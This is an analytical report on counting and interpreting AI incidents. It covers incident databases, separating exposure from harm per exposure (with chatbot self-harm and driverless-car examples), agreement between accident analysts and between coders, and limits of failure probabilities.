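| AIAAIC repository | Contributors | Reviewers | 905 incidents in total by May 2024 |

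At 326 incidents a month, the OECD's monitor would record about 3,900 a year, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. Yet the OECD defines incidents more narrowly, classing near misses as hazards. Some of the difference arises because its software processes many more languages and runs without breaks, and some because it counts the same incident more than once.

### When two reports are one incident

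The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that an article that appears later is likely to become a separate event. Newspapers may cover a death when it happens, again when the family sues, and again at the trial, so one death can produce several entries. The monitor can also fail to merge reports from the same day. On 12 November 2026 it had two entries about candidates suspected of using AI-equipped glasses to cheat in South Korea's tax accountancy exam.

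Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Using a language model, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of entries had risen nearly tenfold, but four cases over two years are too few to establish any trend.

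Editors of the AI Incident Database often have to put many harms into one record. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The reports did not contain enough detail to separate the accidents, so the editors recorded the investigation as a single incident. A translation program or chatbot with millions of users can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. The editors have proposed treating such repetitions as "variants" of a known incident, which would link them without requiring a full entry for each.

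Some incidents have no clear date. Dutch officials wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use, or can say when the harm to the families ended. An editor could record one incident or one for each family. Anyone counting incidents by year has to choose a date and a number of incidents, and these choices can affect the year's total more than all the other entries combined.

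### Three quantities in one count

Suppose the editors solve these problems and create exactly one record for each incident they learn about. The count still combines three things:

recorded count = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being recorded.

A chatbot that answers medical questions shows how they can move in different directions.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
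| Questions answered | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | × 2 |
| Harms per thousand questions | 2 | 1 | × ½ |
| Harms that occur | 2,000 | 2,000 | × 1 |
| Chance that a harm is recorded | 1% | 3% | × 3 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Recorded incidents triple from 20 to 60, although the chatbot harms no more people than before and each answer is half as dangerous. An analyst who sees only these two counts cannot rule out that each answer has become three times as dangerous, since that would produce the same counts if use and recording had stayed constant.

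The same uncertainty affects the rise from 233 to 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database. If the chance that an incident was recorded stayed the same and people used AI three times as much, harm per use fell by almost half. If use grew by only 20%, harm per use rose by about 30%. The total also combines harms that have little in common, so an increase in scams would raise it even if every robot became safer. Scams with faked video or audio are the largest group in Atherton's list, with 22 of the 109 records, while only 7 records concern vehicles, robots, navigation and clinical devices. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that deepfake scams and chatbot-induced delusions have been rising steadily.

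A survey of businesses offers a partial check, because it does not depend on journalists. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents, as defined by the OECD. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said yes, but among those organisations the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey supports some increase in incidents within the affected organisations, but not necessarily a higher failure rate, because they may have used more AI or become better at noticing its failures.

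### Where incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Its chance of being recorded is the product of its chances of passing each stage. The customer's injury in the invented pharmacy example could be lost at any stage.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the pharmacy's case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | The customer bleeds slowly and thinks she is tired |
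| Attribution | Someone connects it with an AI system | The hospital blames the warfarin and never hears about the chatbot |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The chain deletes the conversation after 30 days |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The complaint stays in the marketing department |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper covers the case, but no contributor reads it |
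| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article says "website error", and the editor sees no evidence of AI |

Small changes at each stage have a large combined effect. If the share of incidents that pass each stage rises from 50% to 60%, the share that reach the database rises from 1.6% to 4.7%, or about threefold. The tripling in the chatbot example could therefore occur if doctors, companies, reporters and editors each became only slightly more alert to AI.

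Chatbot errors are particularly hard to detect. A server crash can set off an alarm, but the software that delivers a chatbot's answers handles one that wrongly approves ibuprofen like any other, so a person usually has to notice the mistake. For fraud, the later stages matter more. Mengesha and colleagues cite American surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. At that rate, for every victim who complained, about 20 others would not have, and most complaints never become news.

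The stages make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. A sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related harm to an articulate English speaker has the best chance, especially if a regulator investigates. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian in an American city, the death will almost certainly be recorded. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach the courts have a moderate chance. Slow and widely spread harms mostly go unrecorded. In one example from the paper, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises the residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to challenge it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

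The editors of the AI Incident Database acknowledge this selection bias and tell readers to regard its contents as representative of "public incidents" only. The first records came from searches in which a research assistant read the first three pages of Google results for chosen keywords. Searching more in neglected languages, as Atherton did, corrects part of the bias, but it also changes an incident's chance of being recorded from one year to the next, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

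### Missing denominators

Driverless cars have a clear unit of exposure, miles driven, but some companies do not publish their mileage. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) therefore overstates how complete the data are when it calls driverless cars the one field where analysts can largely measure exposure. For deepfakes, nobody has settled whether to count the files people generate, the people who see them or the situations in which a fake could do damage.

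Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants. But employers and their suppliers don't have to report how many hiring decisions AI influenced, which is the number an analyst needs.

Hospitals have better records but several possible denominators. Suppose a hospital had 10 injuries involving AI in a year. Its AI tools produced 1 million outputs, doctors responded to 5,000 of their recommendations, and the tools were active during 20,000 patient visits. The rate is 10 per million outputs, 2 per thousand recommendations or 0.5 per thousand visits. The count of outputs includes many that no doctor saw, and the count of visits includes some in which AI did almost nothing. Santoro considers the number of recommendations measurable in principle, but most electronic health records do not mark which decisions AI informed. An overall rate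 can also hide differences between groups of patients, as it would have for the health-care model that underestimated Black patients' needs.

As a substitute for usage data, the OECD has tried dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. In a January 2026 conference presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that this ratio was stable. On the monitor's site, it now states that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. Dividing this way removes some of the effect of press attention, because the share stays the same if newspapers publish twice as many AI stories of every kind.

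But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. A year with many product launches and investments in AI companies will lower the share even if each use of AI is as harmful as before. Journalists may also lose interest in a familiar harm while it continues to spread. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that, as a share of the total, coverage of some themes is growing, some intermittent, and some declining. Since the shares must add up to 100%, the share for a theme such as privacy can fall while the number of privacy incidents rises.

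Another possible way to correct for missing incidents is to compare two databases. If one contains 100 incidents and another contains 200, with 50 in both, then the second contains half of the first one's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is 400. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases are missing from their registers. It requires that being in one list doesn't change a case's chance of being in the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely heavily on the news, so an incident in one is unusually likely to be in the other. The estimate would therefore be too low, and it would leave out the harms that no journalist had a chance to cover.

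### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues accept that no correction can turn the count of recorded incidents into a rate. They estimate harm and exposure from other available evidence, and use the databases only for a minimum figure and for details of individual cases.

An analyst begins with a question that, like the earlier one about the pharmacy's conversations, specifies who is at risk, the exposure, the harm and the period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods and assigns each estimate to a tier of evidence. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. Tier 2 combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey. In tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. In tier 4, the analyst abstains because the experts cannot agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100. The least certain estimate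 determines the confidence in the result.

The directions of the two trends then determine the class.

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring, since existing safeguards may be working |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people who are still exposed |
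| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the present policy |

A question is unclassifiable if the analyst cannot determine either trend. The classes do not measure the size of a problem, so a harm can be classed as "mitigating" while more people suffer it every year, if use grows faster than safety improves.

Comparing counts from two periods cancels some errors. If a source misses nine incidents in ten in both years, the number it records still doubles when the true number doubles. The errors don't cancel if the proportion missed changes, as it does when a database's contributors start searching for a particular harm.

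### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The paper counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, whether or not an injury follows. The researchers used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual cases, three reported safety tests, and three were general accounts, one of which drew on OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

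An analyst following the paper's procedure should not infer a trend from the database if either period has fewer than three matches. The 2024 count is below three, but Mengesha and colleagues still describe the matches as consistent in direction with their main estimate, which they built from other sources.

They estimated the number of weekly American users across all chatbots from ChatGPT's user figures, its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users who live in the United States. This gave about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They also used OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had compared how often its successive models gave undesirable answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from this the researchers assumed that 60% of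 answers were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful conversations as a share of exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

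Harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its former level (1.7 / 3) while exposure rose, so the class is "mitigating". The number of records nevertheless rose sixfold. If these estimates are right, exposure and harm per exposure together account for a factor of only 1.7, so the remaining factor of 3.6 must come from a higher chance that a harmful conversation led to a record. Lawsuits and press interest could have raised that chance, and so could a larger share of conversations ending in visible injury. The factor is also very uncertain because chance variation is large in counts as small as two and 12.

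### How much one company's figures decide

The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation rests almost entirely on OpenAI's comparison of its own models. For 2024, the number of harmful conversations is estimated as 60% of all relevant conversations, so an error in the number of users would change both totals but not the percentage. User numbers affect the 2025 percentage only by determining how much weight each month receives. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing improvement, and its comparison can't be checked against the two databases.

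The researchers also had to apply OpenAI's figures to situations OpenAI had not measured. They used the 0.15% from October 2025 for every week since January 2024. They had no data on models before GPT-4o, and they assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. This last assumption became riskier as OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60%. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers and designed to be engaging, had 45 million monthly users worldwide in 2025. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, so a separate estimate for teenagers could be very different.

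OpenAI measured its answers in conversations it called "challenging". If ordinary conversations about suicide are easier to handle, 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high. The ratio between the years would still be correct only if the models had improved equally on easy and difficult conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues use simulation to express their uncertainty. They assume that each estimate of harm has a 95% probability of being within a factor of two of the true value, and each estimate of exposure a 95% probability of being within a factor of 1.5. They then draw many sets of possible values. Harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. In the rest, it changes by less than about 5%, which counts as flat.

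When draws point in opposite directions, the method then reduces the combined weight of the four classes to the difference between the two percentages, about 68%, and divides it among them in proportion to the draws. "Mitigating" receives 58.6% and "escalating" 9.8%, leaving 31.6% for "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that harm per exposure fell. Its reliability also depends on the factors of two and 1.5, which the researchers chose by rough judgement. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although both came from the same user figures and would partly cancel. On the other hand, it makes no separate allowance for the possibility that other companies' chatbots did not improve.

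A comparison of whole years also does not show when the change happened. Under the researchers' assumptions, the share of harmful conversations did not change between January 2024 and July 2025, while use grew rapidly. An analysis in July 2025 would have found more harm and no improvement per conversation. The share then fell from 60% to 8% by October. That fall was proportionally larger than the growth in users over the entire two years, so there were probably fewer harmful conversations in December 2025 than in July, even though the yearly total had risen to 4 million. Someone deciding whether a new safeguard had worked would need the monthly figures.

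### Where the method works and where it gives no answer

The most confident result was for driverless cars. Federal files contained 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, while the estimated mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in the crash figures as high. But NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts in June 2025, midway through the second period, so some of the fall may be due to fewer crashes being recorded under the new rules.

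Three other questions could not be classified. The first concerned data breaches at large financial firms after AI-assisted cyberattacks. Verizon, a telecommunications company that collects breach records from many organisations, counted 117 breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next. Its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The decline among large firms probably reflects a change in which organisations contributed data. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, because attackers do not report them and companies often deal with them privately.

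The researchers found a few documented cases a year of wrongful arrest after a mistaken facial-recognition match. They also found a record of about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years. State and local police carry out most searches, and no one keeps a full inventory of them. The researchers could estimate the share of places whose police use the technology, but a force that searches once a month and one that searches every hour count the same in that estimate.

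Investment scams that use deepfakes left a much larger record. Americans made about 48,000 complaints about investment fraud to the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only the 2025 report had a section on AI. About 4,400 of that year's investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, but many victims may not have known that a video was fake. An analyst would also need to know how many such scams people had received to tell whether they were getting better at resisting them. Mengesha and colleagues thought that exposure had probably grown faster than harm, which would have made the classification "mitigating", but they lacked good enough figures to support this and left the scams unclassified.

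## How far analysts of the same failure agree on its causes

A count of incidents can change because different people report them, even if the amount of harm stays the same. An explanation of a single incident has a similar weakness if it depends on who investigates. Two analysts of the same failure might lead a company to different fixes, such as retraining its staff or rewriting its software. Researchers test for this by giving several analysts the same failure and comparing their answers. They call a method reliable if different analysts, or the same analyst on another day, reach the same result with it, and valid if the result matches an independent standard.

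### Thirty practitioners and the Tempe collision

The fullest test of this kind used the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), Adam Hulme and co-authors asked 30 safety practitioners in Queensland, Australia, to analyse the crash with three methods and to repeat the analyses four weeks later. The participants practised each method for half an hour on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, then worked on the Tempe crash for an hour under exam conditions.

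The three methods were STAMP-CAST, Rasmussen's AcciMap and a new method, AcciNet. *The Accident Network (AcciNet)* describes AcciNet as a way to connect failures with the normal work of the people and machines involved. The researchers gave participants a list of contributory factors for each method, and each analysis had two steps.

| Method | What the researchers supplied | First step | Second step |
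|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 37 factors and eight levels of the road system | Place each factor at a level | Draw links between factors |
| STAMP-CAST | 17 factors and a control structure with 14 channels of control and feedback | Assign each factor to a channel | Classify it as a type of control or feedback failure |
| AcciNet | 35 factors and a network of 19 tasks | Assign each factor to a task | Classify it by type |

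The researchers compared each participant's second analysis with the first, which gave 90 comparisons across the three methods. They also compared the second analyses of ten experienced practitioners, each with those of the other nine. This added 90 comparisons per method and brought the study's total to 360.

### Hit rate and the Matthews correlation

For example, suppose two analysts assign each of the 17 STAMP-CAST factors to one of the 14 channels, agreeing on ten factors and disagreeing on seven. Each agreement counts as a hit (H). Each disagreement counts as both a miss (M), because the first analyst did not predict the second's choice, and a false alarm (F), because the first analyst predicted a choice the second did not make. For each factor, every channel that neither analyst chose counts as a correct rejection (C). There are 17 × 14 = 238 possible assignments, so the analysts have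 10 hits, 7 misses, 7 false alarms and 214 correct rejections.

The hit rate is H / (H + M), or 10 / 17, which is 0.59. It doesn't allow for lucky agreement. Two people who chose at random would agree on one factor in 14 here, but on half of the factors if there were only two channels. The Matthews correlation uses all four numbers:

(H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)].

The correlation is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random choices. The two analysts score 0.56. If they had only two channels to choose from, agreeing on ten of 17 factors would still give a hit rate of 0.59, but the correlation would be 0.18.

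In the results below, the figures for one analyst are means over all 30 participants, and those for two analysts are medians over the 90 comparisons.

| | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, first step, same analyst | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Hit rate, first step, two analysts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Hit rate, second step, same analyst | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Hit rate, second step, two analysts | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
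| Hit rate, both steps, two analysts | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Matthews correlation, same analyst | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Matthews correlation, two analysts | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The researchers set 0.80 as the minimum acceptable hit rate, and no method reached it. Analysts agreed with each other most when using STAMP-CAST, but only 3% of its comparisons passed 0.80 when participants classified the failures. After four weeks, participants repeated little more than half of their own earlier choices with any of the methods.

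The lowest scores came from AcciMap's second step, in which participants drew links between factors to show which decision led to which. These links are the causal claims in an AcciMap. Practitioners often agreed that a factor belonged to Uber's managers or to the state of Arizona, but two practitioners typically shared only about a quarter of their links.

STAMP-CAST's lead over AcciMap may partly reflect a difference in task difficulty, because participants using STAMP-CAST chose a type of failure from a list, while those using AcciMap could link any of 666 pairs of factors. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because ten people form only 45 distinct pairs, and these are not independent, since each person appears in nine of them. However, some of the researchers had helped to devise AcciNet, so they had no obvious reason to favour STAMP-CAST.

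### How the test conditions affect the scores

Agreement in the study was probably higher than it would be in practice. To test the methods alone, the researchers supplied the causal factors, which analysts in a real investigation must identify themselves. The researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own control structures. The participants also all heard the same presentation about the crash, whereas investigators who choose their own witnesses and documents would have more to disagree about.

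Inexperience probably reduced agreement. Before the training, only eight of the 30 participants rated their knowledge of AcciMap as medium or high, two did so for STAMP-CAST, and none did for AcciNet. Most also knew little about road safety. Specialists with months of practice might agree more often. A team that discussed its answers might also be more consistent than people working alone under time pressure, though the researchers did not test this.

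Nobody knows which effect is larger. The study shows how consistently newly trained practitioners organise causes that someone else has found, but not how consistently experts would find those causes themselves.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), assessed whether such analyses are correct by comparing practitioners' results with an expert analysis. All three methods achieved similar, moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. But no accident has a definitive correct analysis, and the expert analysis was itself one group's interpretation, so a low score could partly reflect the experts' errors or debatable choices.

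### When analysts have to find the causes themselves

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared the causes named in four independently published analyses of the 2014 sinking of the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry. Two analyses used AcciMap and two used STAMP. The causes overlapped by 65% between the two STAMP analyses, by 38% between the two AcciMap analyses, and by as little as 8% between analyses that used different methods.

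This comparison is closer to real work than the workshop was, but it uses only one pair of analyses for each method. The STAMP teams may simply have used more similar sources. The overlap also depends on how someone judges whether two differently worded causes are the same. *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), an earlier version of the comparison, covered the same accident and mix of methods but gave 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap. STAMP did better in both versions, so its advantage is better supported than either set of figures.

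Health-care staff in Scotland produced a similar spread. Igene, Johnson and Long (2021), in *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, gave three teams of five practitioners a timeline of a case in which an American hospital began an invasive heart procedure on the wrong patient. The teams had two hours to find the causes. According to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, they drew 15, 21 and 31 causal links. The teams agreed more about the actions of the people directly involved than about the organisation behind them. This is a problem for the systems approach, whose advocates value it mainly for what it reveals about organisations.

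*Lost in translation* (2016) also found little agreement overall between practitioners and experienced researchers. The 13 practitioners collected and analysed incidents from their own workplaces with a software tool based on a systems method, and the researchers then analysed the same data.

A fixed list of causes could make analysts more consistent. Goode and Salmon tested a list with broad and detailed categories in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*. Agreement on the detailed categories was 58.5% in the first round and 64.1% in the second, and they concluded that the list was not yet reliable enough.

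### Why one review preferred AcciMap

Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash and recommended AcciMap. Their review scored the methods on four sets of criteria: the levels of society they cover, their fit with seven principles of accident causation, their soundness as methods, and their practicality. It hardly measured agreement between analysts, so the recommendation does little to contradict AcciMap's weak results.

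The first two sets came from Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap, and the reviewers acknowledge that AcciMap's success on his principles was no surprise. They scored practicality from their own experience of using the methods. They call reliability and validity arguably the most important criteria for a method's soundness, but report that most of the eight methods had little or no evidence on either.

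The review can still show an investigator which methods include governments and regulators. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level. But the review gives little reason to expect two people using AcciMap to draw the same map, and the reviewers warn that AcciMap could be unreliable because it has no built-in list of causes.

### Hindsight and the search for expected causes

Analysts can also agree on a cause and all be wrong. A common reason is hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more foreseeable and avoidable than it was. Dekker points out in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators almost always know more about an accident than the people caught up in it. The official inquiry into the rail crash at Clapham Junction in London, cited in *Improving learning through interactive case studies*, warned that almost any decision can look flawed in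 "the misleading light of hindsight".

Anyone who now reads that Uber removed the second person from its cars knows that the Tempe crash followed, but the managers who made that decision knew only that a new tablet had simplified the note-taking. Investigators using CAST examine why each decision seemed reasonable, which offers some protection against hindsight bias. It cannot remove the bias completely, because they still choose which decisions to examine by working back from the crash. The safety professor Richard Booth argues in *Warp factor* that people who think they have allowed for hindsight are mistaken. A company could measure the bias by asking outsiders to judge a set of past decisions without telling them which ones ended badly.

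The accident model can mislead analysts too. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them assumed a complex but linear path from causes to accident. It concluded that investigators find the causes their model leads them to look for, and that these causes then become the things to fix. An article published by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, makes the same criticism of any model an investigator adopts in advance, including STAMP.

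The *Sewol* comparison supports this criticism. Teams that used the same model agreed on far more causes than teams that used different models, although even the two AcciMap teams agreed on well under half. Some of that gap must come from vocabulary, because an AcciMap lists decisions and events while a STAMP analysis lists failures of control and feedback. But the comparison also suggests that STAMP may be more reliable because it directs every analyst's attention to the same places. Analysts would agree perfectly if a method always led them to blame the operator, so their agreement doesn't show that they found the right causes.

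Investigators can't avoid the problem by working without a model, because they need some idea of how accidents happen to choose documents and witnesses. It would help to analyse important failures with two models and look closely at the causes found with only one of them.

### Judging an investigation by its repairs

Defenders of causal analysis can reply that an investigation should be judged by the fixes it suggests, rather than by the agreement on causes that these studies measure, because its purpose is to prevent another accident. Two analysts may describe the Tempe crash differently, one stressing the operator's boredom and the other the removal of the second person from the car, and both may recommend putting a second person back. Different lists of causes may also both be correct. All seven of Leveson's explanations of the Cali crash could be true together, and an airline could act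 on several of them.

This argument is a good reason not to treat every difference between analysts as an error, but it is a weaker defence of the methods, because the recommendations varied too. Filho and colleagues found in 2017 that the recommendations reflected each analyst's focus and knowledge. In 2018 they found that the STAMP teams made a wider range of recommendations, at several levels of the system, while the AcciMap teams concentrated on the system as a whole. The Scottish teams' proposals also differed in part.

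If two analysts each suggest five useful changes but agree on only two, a company that follows either one still becomes safer. Their disagreement matters more if one of them recommends something useless or harmful, or if the company can afford only one change and they rank the changes differently. The studies of agreement compared only what analysts wrote. To find out how often disagreement matters in these ways, researchers would have to track the repairs and measure their effects.

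### Categories of cause and harm in incident databases

Agreement also matters when counting failures, because someone has to read each report and assign it to a category. The AI Incident Database hosts two main sets of categories. The first, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concerns harm. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. An incident counts as AI harm only if someone or something experienced harm that can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour.

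CSET's definition of AI harm can change which fields look dangerous. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 16 classified incidents in law enforcement and 15 in education, but only 14 of the law enforcement incidents and 6 of the education incidents meet the definition.

The second set of categories, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers technical causes. Coders record what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong. Paeth and colleagues explain that coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and keep the passage of text and the reasoning behind each label so that others can revise it later. The scheme suits failures such as a misread stop sign, but it has no natural place for a deepfake that worked as its maker intended.

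Other collections classify incidents differently. The OECD's categories include the type, severity and geographic scale of harm, while the AIAAIC repository distinguishes 15 kinds of risk, according to *Not My Voice!* (2024). An MIT tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's records by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Even these broad categories can be hard to apply. In Tempe, one coder could reasonably name the operator as the cause and another the software.

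### How often coders agree

Researchers usually report coders' agreement as Cohen's kappa, which, like the Matthews correlation, allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people interrupt AI systems, reports that its two coders agreed on 91% of incidents in a first screening, 80% when they recorded how someone had stopped the system, and 60% when they judged whether a stop was feasible. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. The study advises readers to consider both figures, because kappa can make coders look less reliable than they are when most incidents fall into one category. For example, if two coders each put 90% of incidents in the same category, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so actual agreement of 91% would give a kappa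 of only 0.5, close to the 0.47 from the first screening.

Coders agree much more often when they have detailed records and clear rules. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 failures of a working AI service into four root causes. Engineers refined a rulebook on a trial sample before they began, and a later check of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. They had the service's own incident records, which people who code from newspaper articles don't have. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect kappa of 1, but for only 20 incidents. Coders who agree 83% of the time in the long run would still match on all 20 about one time in 40.

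Causes may be harder to code than harms. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders classified 1,331 incidents involving children and checked their agreement on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the way the system had failed. That would make sense if news reports describe injuries more fully than software. But in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders tried a scheme for AI security incidents on five cases and disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

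Coders can use disagreement to improve their categories. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes how the volunteers who wrote the AIAAIC repository's list of harms made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and looked for definitions on which their agreement was low. Paeth and colleagues, however, report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between CSET's coders but did not remove them, partly because the coders had different cultural and personal backgrounds.

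### Language models as coders

Databases now grow too fast for people to code every record, so researchers increasingly use language models to code them. Three projects have compared a model with human coders. Mengesha and colleagues had both judge whether records matched a question about driverless cars or chatbots. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) had both identify the actions people took to repair a harm and who was involved. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* tested ChatGPT on the paper's security incidents.

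| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement of the model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues: driverless cars (kappa) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Mengesha and colleagues: chatbots (kappa) | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| *What Comes After Harm?*: repairing actions | 93% | 87% |
| *What Comes After Harm?*: people involved | 90% | 79% |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*: security incidents (agreement index) | 0.71 | About 0.55 |

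The 2024 model did clearly worse than people, while the model in the 2026 study agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. MIT reports that its model matches an expert consensus about as closely as two experts match each other. Mengesha and colleagues caution that they had few raters and ran only one model, one time. They also set aside one perfect score because the rater may have seen the model's answers.

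For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes random errors but leaves any mistake the model makes consistently. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three different models vote on how to label 6,639 incidents and treated unanimous labels as the most trustworthy. This is a stronger check, although models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The study also found its measurements were weaker for the 342 incidents written up as news summaries, which is the form most public records of AI harm take.

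### What coding errors do to a count

Coding errors do not cancel out just because a database is large. Suppose untested software updates caused 100 of 1,000 incidents. Coders label 80 of these correctly, but they also give the same label to 10% of the other 900. The database then has 170 incidents with that label, 90 of them mislabelled. If the true number doubles to 200 out of 1,000 the next year, the same error rates produce 160 correct labels and 80 wrong ones, or 240 in total. An analyst would report a rise of 41% when the real rise was 100%.

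Statisticians can correct for this if they know the error rates. They subtract the false labels that would appear if no incident belonged in the category (10% of 1,000, or 100) and divide the remainder by the difference between the two rates (0.8 − 0.1). The counts of 170 and 240 then become 100 and 200. This is an advantage of working with many cases, because a lone investigator has no comparable way to correct a single explanation.

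To learn the error rates, however, someone must establish the true causes of a sample of incidents, and kappa shows only whether coders agree. Two coders could both label the Tempe crash "operator inattentive" without knowing about the withheld braking. The engineers with internal records could establish the causes for such a sample. For incidents known only from the press, Paeth and colleagues warn that the facts about cause may be unavailable or permanently lost.

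## What a low failure rate says about rare, severe failures

Correcting mislabelled causes makes the count of past failures more accurate, but the count still cannot include a disaster that has not happened yet, which is often what a regulator most wants to know about. Analysts have tried to estimate the chance of a disaster from the reliability of a system's parts, from long periods without an accident, and from the number of smaller failures. These estimates all depend on assumptions about how failures arise, and researchers in systems safety and software reliability have disagreed about those assumptions for decades.

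### Leveson's objection to failure probabilities

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) objects that probabilistic risk assessment, which uses event trees and fault trees, usually omits design errors. One of her examples is a US Air Force system with two relief valves. The operator was supposed to open the second valve if the first failed. When the operator commanded the first valve to open, its indicator lights came on, but the valve stayed shut. The lights showed only that power had reached the valve, not that it had moved. The operator therefore left the second valve closed, and an explosion followed.

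An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together. It did not include a probability for the wiring error, and Leveson thinks looking for one would have been a mistake. The error was either in the design or not, and an engineer who knew about it should have removed it. She takes the same view of software, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis* slides also describe as "not random".

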